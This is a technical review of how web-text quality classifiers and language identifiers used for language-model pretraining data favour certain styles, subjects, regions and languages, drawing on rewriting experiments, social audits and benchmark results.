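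The models also differed in which kinds of text they predicted well. The FineWeb-Edu model's perplexity was lower on scientific papers (23.4 against 32.3) but higher on Reddit posts (29.9 against 23.8), and more than twice as high on tweets in African American English.

*Repetition over Diversity* (2026) describes a German dataset built with FineWeb-Edu's scoring instructions and threshold, but with a newer Llama model as the teacher. Any flaw in the instructions can therefore spread to other datasets and languages.

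### Rewriting 100,000 pages

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz randomly sampled 100,000 FineWeb pages and had Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model from Alibaba, rewrite each one in the style of Wikipedia. Qwen had to keep every fact, name and date, add nothing, and stay within 10% of the original length. The researchers then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and with two Nvidia classifiers that use the same encoder but have different teacher models.

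| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | 0.43 |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 0.41 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 0.30 |

Some pages that had failed at a threshold of 3 now passed, but the paper is inconsistent about how many. According to the abstract, FineWeb-Edu's classifier would reverse its decision on about 7% of pages. The body gives 6% for FineWeb-Edu, 5% for NemoCurator Nemotron and over 7% for NemoCurator Mixtral. The 6% figure is probably safer, because the body breaks the results down by classifier.

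Six percent is a lot for a classifier that kept only 7.5% of pages in Hugging Face's held-out sample. Another 6% would increase the number kept by roughly three-quarters.

One published example is a customer's review of a chocolate and rose tea. The original begins "Ok, this is one of the most perfect cups of teas I've had" and scored 0.52. The rewritten version has the heading "Preparation and Experience of a Notable Cup of Tea", refers to the reviewer as "a user", and scored 2.76, which rounds to 3. Rewriting also raised the score of a blog post inviting readers to reply to a haiku, from −0.04 to 1.79. But it slightly lowered the score of a classroom exercise on binary code, from 4.17 to 4.15.

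The rewriting also changed the facts slightly. The tea drinker wrote about making the tea "yesterday" and steeping it three times, and the new version puts all three steepings on one day. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz acknowledge that automatic rewriting introduces inaccuracies, and they treat their numbers as approximate. Still, an error like this can hardly explain a rise of more than two points.

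To see whether the effect was limited to certain subjects, they used another Nvidia classifier to sort FineWeb pages into 26 domains and sampled 20,000 pages from each. The rewritten pages had a higher average score than the originals in every domain. In Books and Literature, about three-quarters of the rewritten pages scored near or above the median for the originals. The original science pages were already among the highest scoring, as expected from the instructions.

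Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz mostly discuss the danger of wrongly kept pages, including propaganda that someone could get into training data by formatting it like an encyclopedia. The same result also suggests that the filter wrongly removes pages. If a rejected page passes once its style is changed, the filter was discarding its facts because of how they were written. A nurse's forum post about side effects could fail while a leaflet with the same information passes.

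### How much of the error comes from the teacher

The small model may have learned to favor encyclopedic prose from Llama's scores. To check those scores, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz gave master's students the same instructions and had three of them rate each of 100 pages. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1 70B, a slightly later model than the one that scored pages for FineWeb-Edu. They conclude that much of the classifier's problem comes from the teacher model.

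The 0.77 figure doesn't apply to the web as a whole. The researchers picked pages whose classifier scores had changed most after rewriting and sampled them evenly across the teacher's scores. High scores are very rare on the web (Llama gave a 5 to about 0.3% of the held-out pages), and an unusually high score is more likely than an average one to be an overestimate. Human raters would therefore tend to score such a sample lower than the teacher did, even if the teacher's errors averaged zero over all pages.

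Human labels are not a perfect standard either. For *Essential-Web v1.0*, six people labeled 1,150 pages by subject, document type, reasoning depth and education level, with three people labeling each half. On average, each person agreed more with two strong language models than with the other people. Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025), in *Judging Quality Across Languages*, had better results after training their raters. Fifteen people rated 511 pages using FineWeb-Edu's instructions, with three raters per page, and a majority agreed on the score for 78.5% of pages. In a pilot without training, some raters had misunderstood the task.

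Ali and colleagues argue that a teacher's ranking of pages matters more than its exact scores. Of the models they tested, Google's Gemma-3-27B best matched the human raters' ranking of pages, although it was relatively poor at matching their scores. A teacher that scores every page too high by the same amount does little harm, since the developer can raise the threshold. Penedo and colleagues chose their threshold by training models on data filtered at several thresholds, which would already have compensated for much of any uniform overscoring.

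Overscoring one style is harder to fix because it changes the ranking, which no threshold can correct. The students' ratings show that Llama scored the selected pages higher than people did, but not whether it favors Wikipedia's style. A more direct check would have Llama and the students score both versions of each page without knowing which was which. If only Llama's scores rose after the rewriting, the bias would come from Llama. If neither set of scores rose, it would come from the small model. If both rose, the classifier's higher scores would be consistent with the scoring instructions.

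### Does the rewriting make pages more useful?

Wikipedia's style puts the subject first, supplies context and uses complete sentences, which may make a text easier to learn from, and the instructions explicitly reward clear writing. This could reasonably justify a moderate rise in the rewritten pages' scores, but not the rise in the tea review's score, because neither version of the review contains a key concept from a school curriculum.

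*Recycling the Web* (2025) describes REWIRE, a method that uses a language model to rewrite web pages for training. The pages' quality scores before and after rewriting were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.179 (1 would mean the same order). The paper takes this as a sign that rewriting can turn poor pages into good ones. But the correlation would also be low if the score mostly measured style, which rewriting replaces, so the scores alone can't show which explanation is right.

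Training experiments provide better evidence. For *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, a team that included several of FineWeb's creators, trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on different mixtures of original and rewritten pages. "High" pages had a FineWeb-Edu score of 4 or 5, and "low" pages had 0 or 1. Model scores are averages over 12 benchmarks.

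| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| High pages | 11.82 |
| Half high pages, half Wikipedia-style rewrites of high pages | 13.14 |
| Half high pages, half tutorials made from low pages | 12.99 |
| Low pages | 8.83 |
| Half low pages, half tutorials made from low pages | 9.63 |

Rewriting helped in every comparison, so the defender is at least partly right that form matters for training. But a model trained only on low-scoring pages and tutorials made from them still did clearly worse than one trained on unrewritten high-scoring pages, so the filter's score seems to reflect something that a new format doesn't add. The tutorials are an imperfect test of style, because turning a page into step-by-step instructions can change what it teaches.

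Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2026), in *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier*, ran a similar comparison in Portuguese. They selected pages with high and low scores for educational or scientific value, had a model rewrite them in four styles, and continued training Llama-2-7B on each set. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, rewriting raised the result for high-scoring pages from 37.7 to 41.0. It raised the result for low-scoring pages by only about half a point, to 35.8, which is still below the result for the original high-scoring pages.

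The rewritten sets contained about four times as much distinct text, which may explain some of the gain, but not the difference between high-scoring and low-scoring pages. The pattern mostly disappeared with a smaller model of 1.1 billion parameters. Almeida and colleagues also ran each experiment only once. On general-knowledge questions, the larger model did better with the high-scoring originals alone than with the rewrites added, perhaps because the rewriting distorted some facts.

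The models that Penedo and colleagues trained also provide evidence that the filter selects by subject. The FineWeb-Edu model had lower perplexity than the FineWeb model on Wikipedia articles about the natural and physical sciences (10.5 against 12.9), but higher perplexity on those about arts and entertainment (19.0 against 13.7). Because Wikipedia articles share a style, a filter that selected only for encyclopedic style would not obviously explain this difference.

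None of these experiments used the pages that matter most here, those that fail the filter as written but pass after rewriting. A direct test would train one model on the originals of those pages, a second on the rewrites, and a third on pages that pass without rewriting, with subjects and amount of text matched across the three sets. If the second model performed as well as the third, the rewriting would have made the pages useful for training, and accepting them would be correct. If it did no better than the first, the filter would be selecting for a style with no training value.

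The reverse experiment would test whether the filter removes informative text because of its tone. Researchers could rewrite passing pages as casual forum posts, select the rewrites that fail the filter, and train a model on them. If that model answered questions about the pages' contents as well as one trained on the originals, the filter would be discarding useful text.

Developers can also use more than one classifier. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) compared the pages that FineWeb-Edu's classifier and a DCLM-based classifier rated highly in one 2021 crawl. Only 368 websites were in the top 1,000 for both. Nvidia's team therefore combined several classifiers, so that a good page rejected by one could still be kept by another.

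## Filters trained to recognise a reference collection

The filters for GPT-3 and DCLM use a page's resemblance to a reference set as a measure of quality. They have no written grading instructions like those behind FineWeb-Edu's scores.

### From GPT-3 to DCLM

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, describes how OpenAI reduced 45 terabytes of compressed Common Crawl text to 570 gigabytes, mainly by keeping pages that resembled its reference collections. The filter was a logistic regression, which adds up positive or negative weights for the words on a page and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. OpenAI has not released the filter, so outside researchers study copies built from the published description.

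GPT-3's filter had a soft threshold. As Gao (2021) explains in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, the software draws a random number for each page from a Pareto distribution, which yields many small numbers and a few large ones, and keeps the page if the number exceeds 1 − *s*, where *s* is the page's score. In the usual software version of that distribution, the page's chance of being kept is 1 ÷ (2 − *s*)^α, so a higher α makes the filter stricter. *The Pile* (2021), an open dataset, used a copy of this filter with α set to 3, which gave a page that scored 0 a 12.5% chance of being kept, compared with 30% for a score of 0.5 and 75% for a score of 0.9.

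Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) created DCLM in *DataComp-LM* so that researchers could compare filters on the same pool of web text, with the same model design and amount of training. Their best filter was a fastText classifier trained on 200,000 reference texts and 200,000 random web pages. Half of the reference texts came from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic dataset of instructions and answers. The other half were questions from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum, each paired with its top-voted answer. The filter kept the highest-scoring 10% of pages.

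Some developers avoided such classifiers. *Dolma* (2024) describes how the Allen Institute filtered the dataset for its first OLMo models using rules about punctuation and page layout instead. The developers also had a score for how closely each page resembled Wikipedia, and were surprised that their rules barely changed the shares of high-, medium- and low-scoring pages, so the rules and the score evidently measure different things.

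### What the score rewards

Suppose that a classifier trains on equal numbers of reference texts and web pages and learns to separate them as well as possible. Its score for a page *x* is then

*s*(*x*) = *p*ref(*x*) ÷ (*p*ref(*x*) + *p*web(*x*)),

where *p*ref and *p*web are the probabilities of such a page in the reference set and on the web. Accuracy and usefulness don't appear in the formula. Any feature that is more common in the reference set raises the score, whether or not it has anything to do with quality. A feature that is equally common in both sets has no effect, however important it is.

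For example, when Li and colleagues tested Wikipedia as a reference set, they noticed that at least 90% of its articles had a "See Also" or "References" heading. If 2% of ordinary web pages had one too, the heading alone would multiply a page's odds of looking like Wikipedia by 45, raising a score of 0.10 to 0.83 (assuming the heading is independent of the page's other features). The team deleted these headings before training the classifier, but this fix works only for giveaways that developers notice.

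A classifier's bias towards texts of a certain length is easier to miss. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier with OpenOrca, a collection of instructions and answers, as the reference set. OpenOrca's texts are shorter than typical web pages, and the classifier gave short web pages higher scores. Restricting the lengths of the OpenOrca texts did not remove this bias. It disappeared only when the team also used shorter web pages for comparison, so that length no longer distinguished the two sets. A classifier trained with another reference set, KnowledgePile, did not have this bias.

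### What the benchmark gains establish

Developers use these filters because they can raise benchmark scores. Li and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens each, changing the filter's reference set but always keeping the top 10% of pages. CORE is their average over 22 tests, scaled so that 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The first row comes from a separate comparison in the same paper with the same training settings.

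| Reference set | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| No quality classifier | 38.3 | 25.4 |
| OpenHermes and "Explain Like I'm Five" | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| Pages popular on Reddit | 34.7 | 25.0 |
| Mix like GPT-3's | 37.5 | 24.4 |

With a higher learning rate, the winning filter raised the MMLU score from 25.5% to 38.3%. Leaked test questions don't seem to explain these gains, since a model's score rose from 51.8% to 52.7% when the team removed text that overlapped with MMLU from the filtered data. A 7-billion-parameter model trained for much longer reached 64%, close to the 66% of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which took more than six times as much compute to train.

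This is good evidence that DCLM's filter selects text from which models learn more of what these tests measure. It doesn't show that text is better whenever it resembles a respected collection, since the three more traditional reference sets all gave lower CORE scores than using no classifier. The 0.8-point deficit for the GPT-3-style mix could be noise, because the team could not properly study variation between runs, but the deficits for Wikipedia and Reddit are larger.

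The team also chose its reference set based on results on these benchmarks. Many of the tests consist of questions and answers, as do the reference texts it chose, so part of the gain may come from the matching format. Nait Saada and colleagues compared several reference sets and found that none was best on every test, though the DCLM combination did consistently well.

A filter's agreement with human judgment does not reliably predict its usefulness. Li and colleagues asked 16 AI students and professors to judge about 500 pages. The filter that agreed with them best asked a language model whether each page was suitable for training. Given one page people had approved and one they had rejected, it ranked the approved page higher about 82% of the time, compared with about 73% for both the best and the worst fastText filters. But the model trained on the pages it selected had a CORE score of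 about 28.5, while models trained on the selections of several fastText filters scored above 31. Li and colleagues suspect that people choose too narrow a range of pages.

Stricter filtering can also make models worse. Gao trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on equal amounts of text from a GPT-3-style filter set to six levels of strictness. As the filter became stricter, average accuracy on 13 tests rose and then fell. The share of pages resembling books held steady until the filter was discarding about 60% of its input, then dropped sharply, and pages resembling medical abstracts began to disappear even earlier. Gao attributes the decline to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once people optimize for the measure. The filter's reference set was pages popular on Reddit, so strict filtering favored similar pages over good pages of other kinds.

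The strictest setting in that experiment discarded 93% of pages, and Gao puts the figure for GPT-3 at 98.7%. For DCLM, however, keeping 10% of pages worked better than keeping 15% or 20%. DCLM had a different reference set, and its pages had already passed other filters, so we can infer little about one filter's best threshold from another's.

### Scoring school newspapers

A benchmark average doesn't show whose writing a filter removes. Gururangan, Card and colleagues carried out the first social audit of this kind of filter in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022). They rebuilt GPT-3's classifier, using Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit as the reference set, then scored 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers. School newspapers suit the audit because they are all the same kind of publication and can be linked to census data by the school's ZIP code.

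For 968 of the schools, the team could estimate how each characteristic related to the average score when the others were held constant:

| Difference between schools | Difference in average score, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| County entirely rural instead of entirely urban | −6.9 |
| 10 percentage points more adults with a degree | +0.6 |
| Home values twice as high | +1.0 |
| Twice as many students | +0.6 |
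| Public instead of private | +1.5 |

Each effect is modest, but they add up. One school might have 250 students and be in an entirely rural county, where 15% of adults have degrees and the typical home costs $100,000. Another might have 2,000 students and be in an entirely urban county, where 60% have degrees and the typical home costs $800,000. The estimates imply a gap of about 14 points between the two. With α at 9, a setting at which the filter in *The Pile* keeps 6% of pages, a page that scores 0.34 is about twice as likely to be kept as one that scores 0.20.

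The characteristics in the analysis explain only 14% of the variation between schools, and they don't show which features of the writing affect the classifier's scores. In a separate analysis of 10,000 opinion pieces, Gururangan and colleagues found that articles about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, whereas the OpenOrca classifier gives shorter text higher scores. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. The comparison of schools did not control for subject or length. Students at wealthier schools may write longer articles and more about national politics, or their prose may be closer to that of professional journalists. In either case, the filter would remove more of what students at poorer and rural schools write.

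The sample covers only school newspapers that used one website template and kept their archives online, so it isn't representative of all schools. It probably leaves out the poorest schools and wealthy ones with their own platforms.

The team also compared the filter's scores with three other standards:

- **Factual reliability:** About 9,900 articles from reliable news outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones had no significant difference in scores.
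- **Exam grades:** Across 12,100 essays from an English proficiency exam, the filter's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' grades. The essay question mattered far more, and essays about advertising scored especially high.
- **Literary merit:** Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays tended to score lower than fan fiction.

These standards have biases of their own, as Gururangan and colleagues acknowledge, and nobody designed the filter to check facts or judge poetry. But the result for news is a serious problem for anyone who reads the score as general quality, because a false article in a professional style has the features that the classifier learned to recognise. The team did not train any language models, so the audit doesn't show how losing more rural or working-class writing would affect one.

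### Why the selected pages don't match the reference set

The usual argument for these filters is that the reference set would be ideal training data if it were larger, so developers should look for more text like it. Nait Saada and colleagues at Apple and Oxford tested this by training 350-million-parameter models on progressively stricter selections from a large web dataset. They measured how well each model answered the easier ARC science questions and predicted text from the reference set.

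For most reference sets, stricter filtering improved the ARC results, but prediction of the reference set improved at first and then got worse. With OpenOrca or KnowledgePile as the reference, models trained on the most strictly filtered pages predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on unfiltered pages. Both measures kept improving only when the reference set was the ARC questions themselves.

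The score formula shows how this can happen. Suppose conversational explanations make up 20% of the reference set and 20% of the web, while formal worked answers make up 5% of the reference set and 0.5% of the web. The explanations score 0.5 and the worked answers score 0.91. A filter with a threshold of 0.9 therefore discards all the conversational explanations, although they are four times as common as worked answers in the reference set. A model trained on the selected pages will predict worked answers well but will be bad at predicting the conversational explanations that make up a fifth of the reference set.

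To check this, the team divided KnowledgePile into ten bands by classifier score. As filtering became stricter, models got steadily better at predicting text in the top band and much worse at predicting text in the bottom one. In effect, the filter discards part of the reference set along with part of the web.

Nait Saada and colleagues argue that it helps when a classifier gives lower scores to reference texts that resemble the web, because the web is so noisy that those texts are probably worse. They found that further training on the highest-scoring part of KnowledgePile improved ARC results more than training on the same amount of text from the whole set. They also tested a method that matches the reference set's distribution. With OpenOrca as the reference, models trained on that method's selection predicted the reference set better than models trained on the classifier's selection,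 but scored lower on ARC.

But text can resemble the web without being bad. Everyday language is common online, so the formula penalizes it even when the reference set contains plenty of it. Scores on ARC's science questions would probably not reflect the loss of everyday language.

The team makes the stronger claim that filtered web pages can be better training data than the reference set even when the reference set is large enough. To test this, they used OpenOrca to select the top 20% of the web dataset and treated that selection as a new, practically unlimited reference set. A model trained on it reached 50.1% accuracy. They then trained a second classifier to recognise the new set, and a model trained on the top 1% of its selection reached 53.8%. However, the new reference set was itself a loosely filtered sample of the web, so the result may mostly repeat the finding that stricter filtering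 helps. It doesn't show that filtered web pages would beat an equally large collection of a different kind, such as edited textbooks.

Another experiment casts more doubt on the score as a measure of quality. Nait Saada and colleagues reason that if one dataset is cleaner than another, a model trained on the cleaner one should be better at predicting even the dirtier text. This mostly held when they damaged pages by scrambling their words, but not when they compared bands of pages ranked by the OpenOrca classifier. Models trained on some middle bands predicted the top 5% of pages better than a model trained on that top 5%, possibly because the middle bands were more varied.

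### Combining filters that disagree

The FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers favour largely different pages, which suggests that they measure different things. *Nemotron-CC* found that they agreed even less about individual pages than about websites. Of the 11.4 million pages that at least one classifier rated highly, only 10% were rated highly by both. FineWeb-Edu's most frequent sites included Britannica and NASA, while DCLM's included LiveJournal, IMDb and FanFiction.net.

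Because of this disagreement, a developer who uses only one classifier will discard millions of pages that the other rates highly, though the disagreement doesn't show which classifier is right about any page. The loss matters in a long training run because each filter removes about 90% of its input, and much of what remains is duplicated. *Nemotron-CC* estimates that DCLM's dataset has about 1 trillion unique tokens and FineWeb-Edu 0.2 trillion, whereas Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 15 trillion. A developer can repeat the same text, but the benefit shrinks after about four passes.

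Nvidia's team combined DCLM's classifier with its own two educational-value classifiers. It left out FineWeb-Edu's classifier because of licensing concerns about the Llama 3 labels used to train it. The team ranked all pages by each classifier's score, divided each ranking into 20 equal bands, and gave each page the highest band it received from any of the three classifiers.

The combination labeled 25% of tokens as high quality, compared with 8% to 14% for individual classifiers. Models with 8 billion parameters averaged 59.4% on ten benchmarks when trained on a trillion tokens from the combined selection, 59.0% with FineWeb-Edu's selection and 58.4% with DCLM's. The differences are small, but the combination supplied two to three times as much text as either filter without lowering the average.

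Taking the highest of the three ratings lets through any page that one classifier wrongly rates highly, and it still misses pages that all three underrate. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that Nvidia's two classifiers share FineWeb-Edu's tendency to favor Wikipedia's style. DCLM's classifier was trained partly on Reddit answers, so it may rate some informal explanations higher. But all three may still underrate a rural school's newspaper, which resembles neither a lesson nor a Reddit answer.

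## Country and language: which regions' pages are lost

A language identifier usually removes pages in the wrong language before a quality filter scores the rest. For an English dataset, this is one of the largest cuts. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 60% of the web text that reached FineWeb's English check failed it, and presents a dataset built from that rejected text. Most of the rejected pages were in other languages, so an English dataset excludes them by design.

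Language identifiers also make mistakes that depend on where a page comes from. They mislabel text from large languages as small ones, so it ends up in the small languages' datasets, and they give low English scores to some English pages, especially those from Asia.

### Small languages with large relatives

FineWeb2 sorted the rejected pages with GlotLID, a fastText classifier that has labels for about 1,880 languages. A page in any other language is either dropped or mislabeled as one of these.

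Most language identifiers rely on short sequences of letters, and related languages share many of these. Asturian, a small language of northern Spain, looks a lot like Spanish. Suppose a crawl contains a million Spanish pages and a thousand Asturian ones, and the identifier labels 0.5% of the Spanish pages as Asturian. The Asturian dataset then gets 5,000 Spanish pages and at most 1,000 Asturian ones, so at least 83% of it is in the wrong language. The same identifier would score very well on a test with equal numbers of pages in each language.

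Penedo and colleagues found that wrong-language pages sometimes made up more than 90% of a small language's data. To measure this, they listed words common in each language but uncommon in others, then counted the pages that contained none of them. Most languages had very little contamination by this measure, but about a third of 1,900 languages were above 10%.

For that third, the team removed pages that contained none of the listed words. Some lists, such as those for English-based pidgins, were too short to rely on, so the team also kept pages whose address contained the language's name or code. In a manual check of three languages, precision improved by almost 30% for some. The filter can also remove pages in the right language, since a short page may contain none of the listed words.

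A strict threshold on the identifier's confidence is a cruder way to keep wrong-language pages out, and it removes a far larger share of pages in some languages than in others. An earlier multilingual dataset, mC4, required a score of 0.7 for every language. Penedo and colleagues trained separate models on data filtered at different thresholds in nine languages. Arabic and Russian did best with thresholds above 0.8, while Swahili did best at around 0.3. That threshold already removed almost 65% of the Swahili pages, so 0.7 would have removed even more. The team therefore set each language's threshold at one standard deviation below its median score, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9.

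*HPLT v2*, a dataset covering 193 languages, shows the same pattern of contamination. In *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)*, Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues (2025) read random pages in 22 languages they spoke. In most of these languages, up to 3% of the pages were in the wrong language. The share was 7% for Norwegian Nynorsk (the less common of Norway's two written standards), 11% for Scottish Gaelic and 31% for Asturian.

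These errors can do less harm in larger languages. Slovak has about five million speakers and a close relative, Czech, but its measured contamination was too low for FineWeb2 to apply its word-list repair. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan, 2026), an AI agent searched the 26.5 million Slovak pages for systematic defects, and a native speaker checked samples of what it found. The agent's rules for Czech and mixed Czech-Slovak text selected only 0.12% and 0.17% of pages. These rules don't catch every case, and other language identifiers disagreed with the Slovak label on 3.1% of pages. The largest defect was a network of machine-generated spam sites, which made up 5.3% of the pages and 12% of the words and had passed all of FineWeb2's filters.

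### How well identifiers work on web text

Developers usually test language identifiers on clean text, such as professional translations. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) provides a harder test, with 373,230 lines of text from Common Crawl in 109 languages. Volunteers, mostly language researchers working in languages they speak, marked which parts of each page were in their language.

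The team ran eight identifiers on these web lines and on five existing test sets. The table shows average F1 scores for five of the identifiers on the web lines and on FLORES+, a set of translated sentences.

| Identifier | Translated sentences | Web text |
|---|---|---|
| CLD2 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| fastText | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| GlotLID | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| OpenLID-v2 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| CLD3 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

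Each average covers only the languages that the identifier supports, so the two columns involve different languages. CLD2 leads on web text partly because it supports only 68 of the 109 languages, while GlotLID supports 96. When unsupported languages count as zero, GlotLID leads by 0.60 to 0.50.

GlotLID's training data probably explains much of its drop from 0.97 to 0.69. For many small languages, the only text available to train an identifier is religious, usually a Bible translation. GlotLID scored 0.93 on Bible verses, but a classifier trained only on scripture in a language may not recognize that language in a recipe or a football report.

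In FineWeb2, 70% of the 1,868 combinations of language and script get more than half of their pages from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. Penedo and colleagues attribute this to both the shortage of other text online and the language identifier's narrow training data. Their figures don't separate the two causes.

The web test may still be too easy. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues could not ask volunteers to search random web pages for a rare language, so they used existing identifiers to find candidate pages. Pages that every identifier had missed never reached the volunteers.

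Replacing these small classifiers with a large language model would be expensive and might not help. On a combined test of African languages, OpenAI's GPT-5 had an F1 score of 0.67, compared with 0.91 for GlotLID, although GlotLID benefited from the Bible text in that test. Newer language models may do better.

### Reading websites' "about me" pages

A page written in English can come from anywhere, so language labels are little help in working out which countries a filter favors. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied this in *AboutMe* using what website owners write about themselves. They collected 10.3 million websites that had an "about" or "bio" page in Common Crawl, and paired each of those pages with a random page from the same site. They used the "about" or "bio" page to learn who ran the site, and ran ten filters on the random page.

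Each site was assigned the country that its "about" page mentioned most often. Software picked out the place names and used the surrounding words to decide, for example, whether "Alexandria" was in Virginia or Egypt. This method assigned a country to 63% of sites. In a manual check of 200 pages, its accuracy was 79% or 91%, depending on the measure.

Occupations required more care, because an "about" page may also mention customers or colleagues. The team labeled a thousand sentences by hand and trained a model to recognize self-descriptions, such as "I am a designer, entrepreneur, and mother". For topics, they grouped the "about" pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary.

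Six of the ten filters measure quality. Four of these are classifiers, including a copy of GPT-3's filter, that compare a page with a reference set. The fifth measures how predictable a page is to a simple language model trained on Wikipedia. The sixth is a group of 19 rules from DeepMind's Gopher model about length, repetition and symbols. The other four filters are language identifiers that score how English a page is.

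For the filters that produce a score, Lucy and colleagues worked out which pages a developer would keep by taking only the top 10%, and which pages a developer would remove by cutting only the bottom 10%. If a filter treated a group like the average, the developer would keep 10% of the group's pages in the first case and remove 10% in the second. The table shows the groups with the highest rates for five filters.

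| Filter | Topic most often in the top 10% | Topic most often in the bottom 10% | Occupation or role most often in the top 10% | Occupation or role most often in the bottom 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of GPT-3's filter | News, 27% | Homes, 21% | Correspondent, 38% | Home inspector, 33% |
| Resemblance to pages linked from Reddit | News, 32% | Real estate, 20% | Game developer, 43% | Home inspector, 31% |
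| Resemblance to pages cited by Wikipedia | News, 28% | Blogs, 21% | Correspondent, 32% | Quilter, 25% |
| Resemblance to Wikipedia | University research, 26% | Cleaning services, 22% | Laureate, 35% | Wedding planner, 21% |
| fastText English score | Blogs, 22% | Fashion, 21% | Christian, 32% | Lighting designer, 19% |

The quality classifiers mostly sort pages by subject. A home inspector's website is unlike a newspaper or an encyclopedia, so it scores low however well the inspector writes. Pages that used more of an occupation's specialized vocabulary than usual tended to score even higher if the filter already favored that occupation, but in low-scoring occupations such words didn't help or lowered the score. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations also scored slightly lower on all five model-based quality filters.

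Every filter favored individuals' pages over organizations' pages, although the team had expected the reverse because organizations can afford editors. Companies' pages tend to be shorter and more repetitive, and many are lists of products.

### English pages from Asia

Several filters gave low scores to pages from Asia. CLD2 was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. The gap was much smaller for the Gopher rules, which removed 31% of pages from Eastern Asia and 26% from Northern Europe.

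Subject matter explains part of this. About 29% of the Eastern Asian websites belonged to a single cluster about equipment and product quality, a topic that many filters score low wherever the page comes from. A filter that gives product catalogs low scores would therefore remove many Eastern Asian pages even if geography had no direct effect on its scores.

Lucy and colleagues used regressions to separate these influences, controlling for a page's topic and length, whether the site belonged to an individual or an organization, and whether its country was one of the main English-speaking ones. Asia still had the lowest English scores of any continent on all four language identifiers. For the quality classifiers, however, topic generally mattered more than location. A country's gross domestic product had no significant relationship with its pages' scores, so the pattern isn't simply a divide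 between rich and poor countries.

To find out why, the team looked at the paragraphs that the identifiers had marked as non-English. Some were in English but contained many names of people, products or places from outside the English-speaking world. Others were in another language, because the pages mixed languages or repeated their content in translation. Regions whose pages contained more of these paragraphs had lower English scores, with a correlation of about −0.79.

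The second group is harder to call an error. A Taiwanese manufacturer's page might describe a product in English and then repeat the description in Chinese. An identifier that gives this page a middling English score is right about the page as a whole. But the developer removes whole pages, so a strict threshold discards the English half along with the Chinese half. Developers could avoid this by scoring each paragraph separately. Burchell and colleagues already publish language labels for the segments within each page, which would let a developer keep only the English ones.

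The audit probably understates the loss. Lucy's team included only pages with a fastText English score above 0.5, so the English pages it scored lowest never entered the data. But no particular developer used the audit's bottom-10% cut. C4 required a score of 0.99 from one identifier, and *The Pile* required 0.50 from another. The team also tested each filter separately, while in practice a page has to pass several.

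How a developer uses a score can matter as much as the score itself. In *QuRating*, Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024) trained a model to rate pages on qualities such as educational value and writing style, using GPT-3.5's judgments of which of two texts was better. They could then draw pages at random with probability proportional to exp(*s* ÷ *τ*), rather than keep only the top pages. Here *s* is the rating and *τ* controls how much ratings count. As *τ* rises, the selection goes from almost all top-rated pages to a nearly random sample.

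Suppose one region's pages average half a point lower than another's, and ratings in both regions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. If the developer keeps only pages that reach the other region's top 10%, the lower-rated region's pages survive less than 40% as often. With random selection at *τ* = 2, they survive about 78% as often. Wettig and colleagues found that sampling at *τ* = 2 also gave more consistent results across tasks, while strict selection produced models that excelled at some tasks and did poorly on others.

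### What the web lacks and what filters remove

*AboutMe* compares pages before and after filtering. Two audits from 2026 instead describe datasets as they stand, where a region may be scarce because it has few web pages rather than because filters removed them.

In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) added region labels to all 30.9 billion pages of FineWeb and FineWeb2. They found text about every cultural subject they looked for in every large world region, but the amount differed between regions by more than a hundredfold. The gaps between individual countries are even wider. The labels identify 1.33 billion pages as British English and 546 as Chichewa from Malawi.

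The region labels come only from clues in web addresses, such as a .uk ending or a language code, and cover 26% of the pages. Even labels assigned with the highest confidence matched the region declared in the page's own code only 41% of the time, and the server's location 22% of the time. The labels are clearly a rough guide, though a mismatch isn't always an error, since an Egyptian cook may publish on a French server.

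Using web addresses to identify a page's region also introduces a regional bias. British English is the largest group in the data, presumably because British sites often use .uk while American ones mostly use .com. Burchell and colleagues found that for many African languages, most pages came from general addresses such as .com, so this method will tend to undercount Africa.

Sampling can also create apparent gaps. An earlier version of the *FineWeb-CLaR* analysis used a sample of FineWeb that kept only about one-fiftieth of the English data, and text from across the Caribbean seemed to be missing. The gap disappeared when Al Ghussin and colleagues analyzed the full data, because much of the Caribbean's text is in English and the sample had left most of it out.

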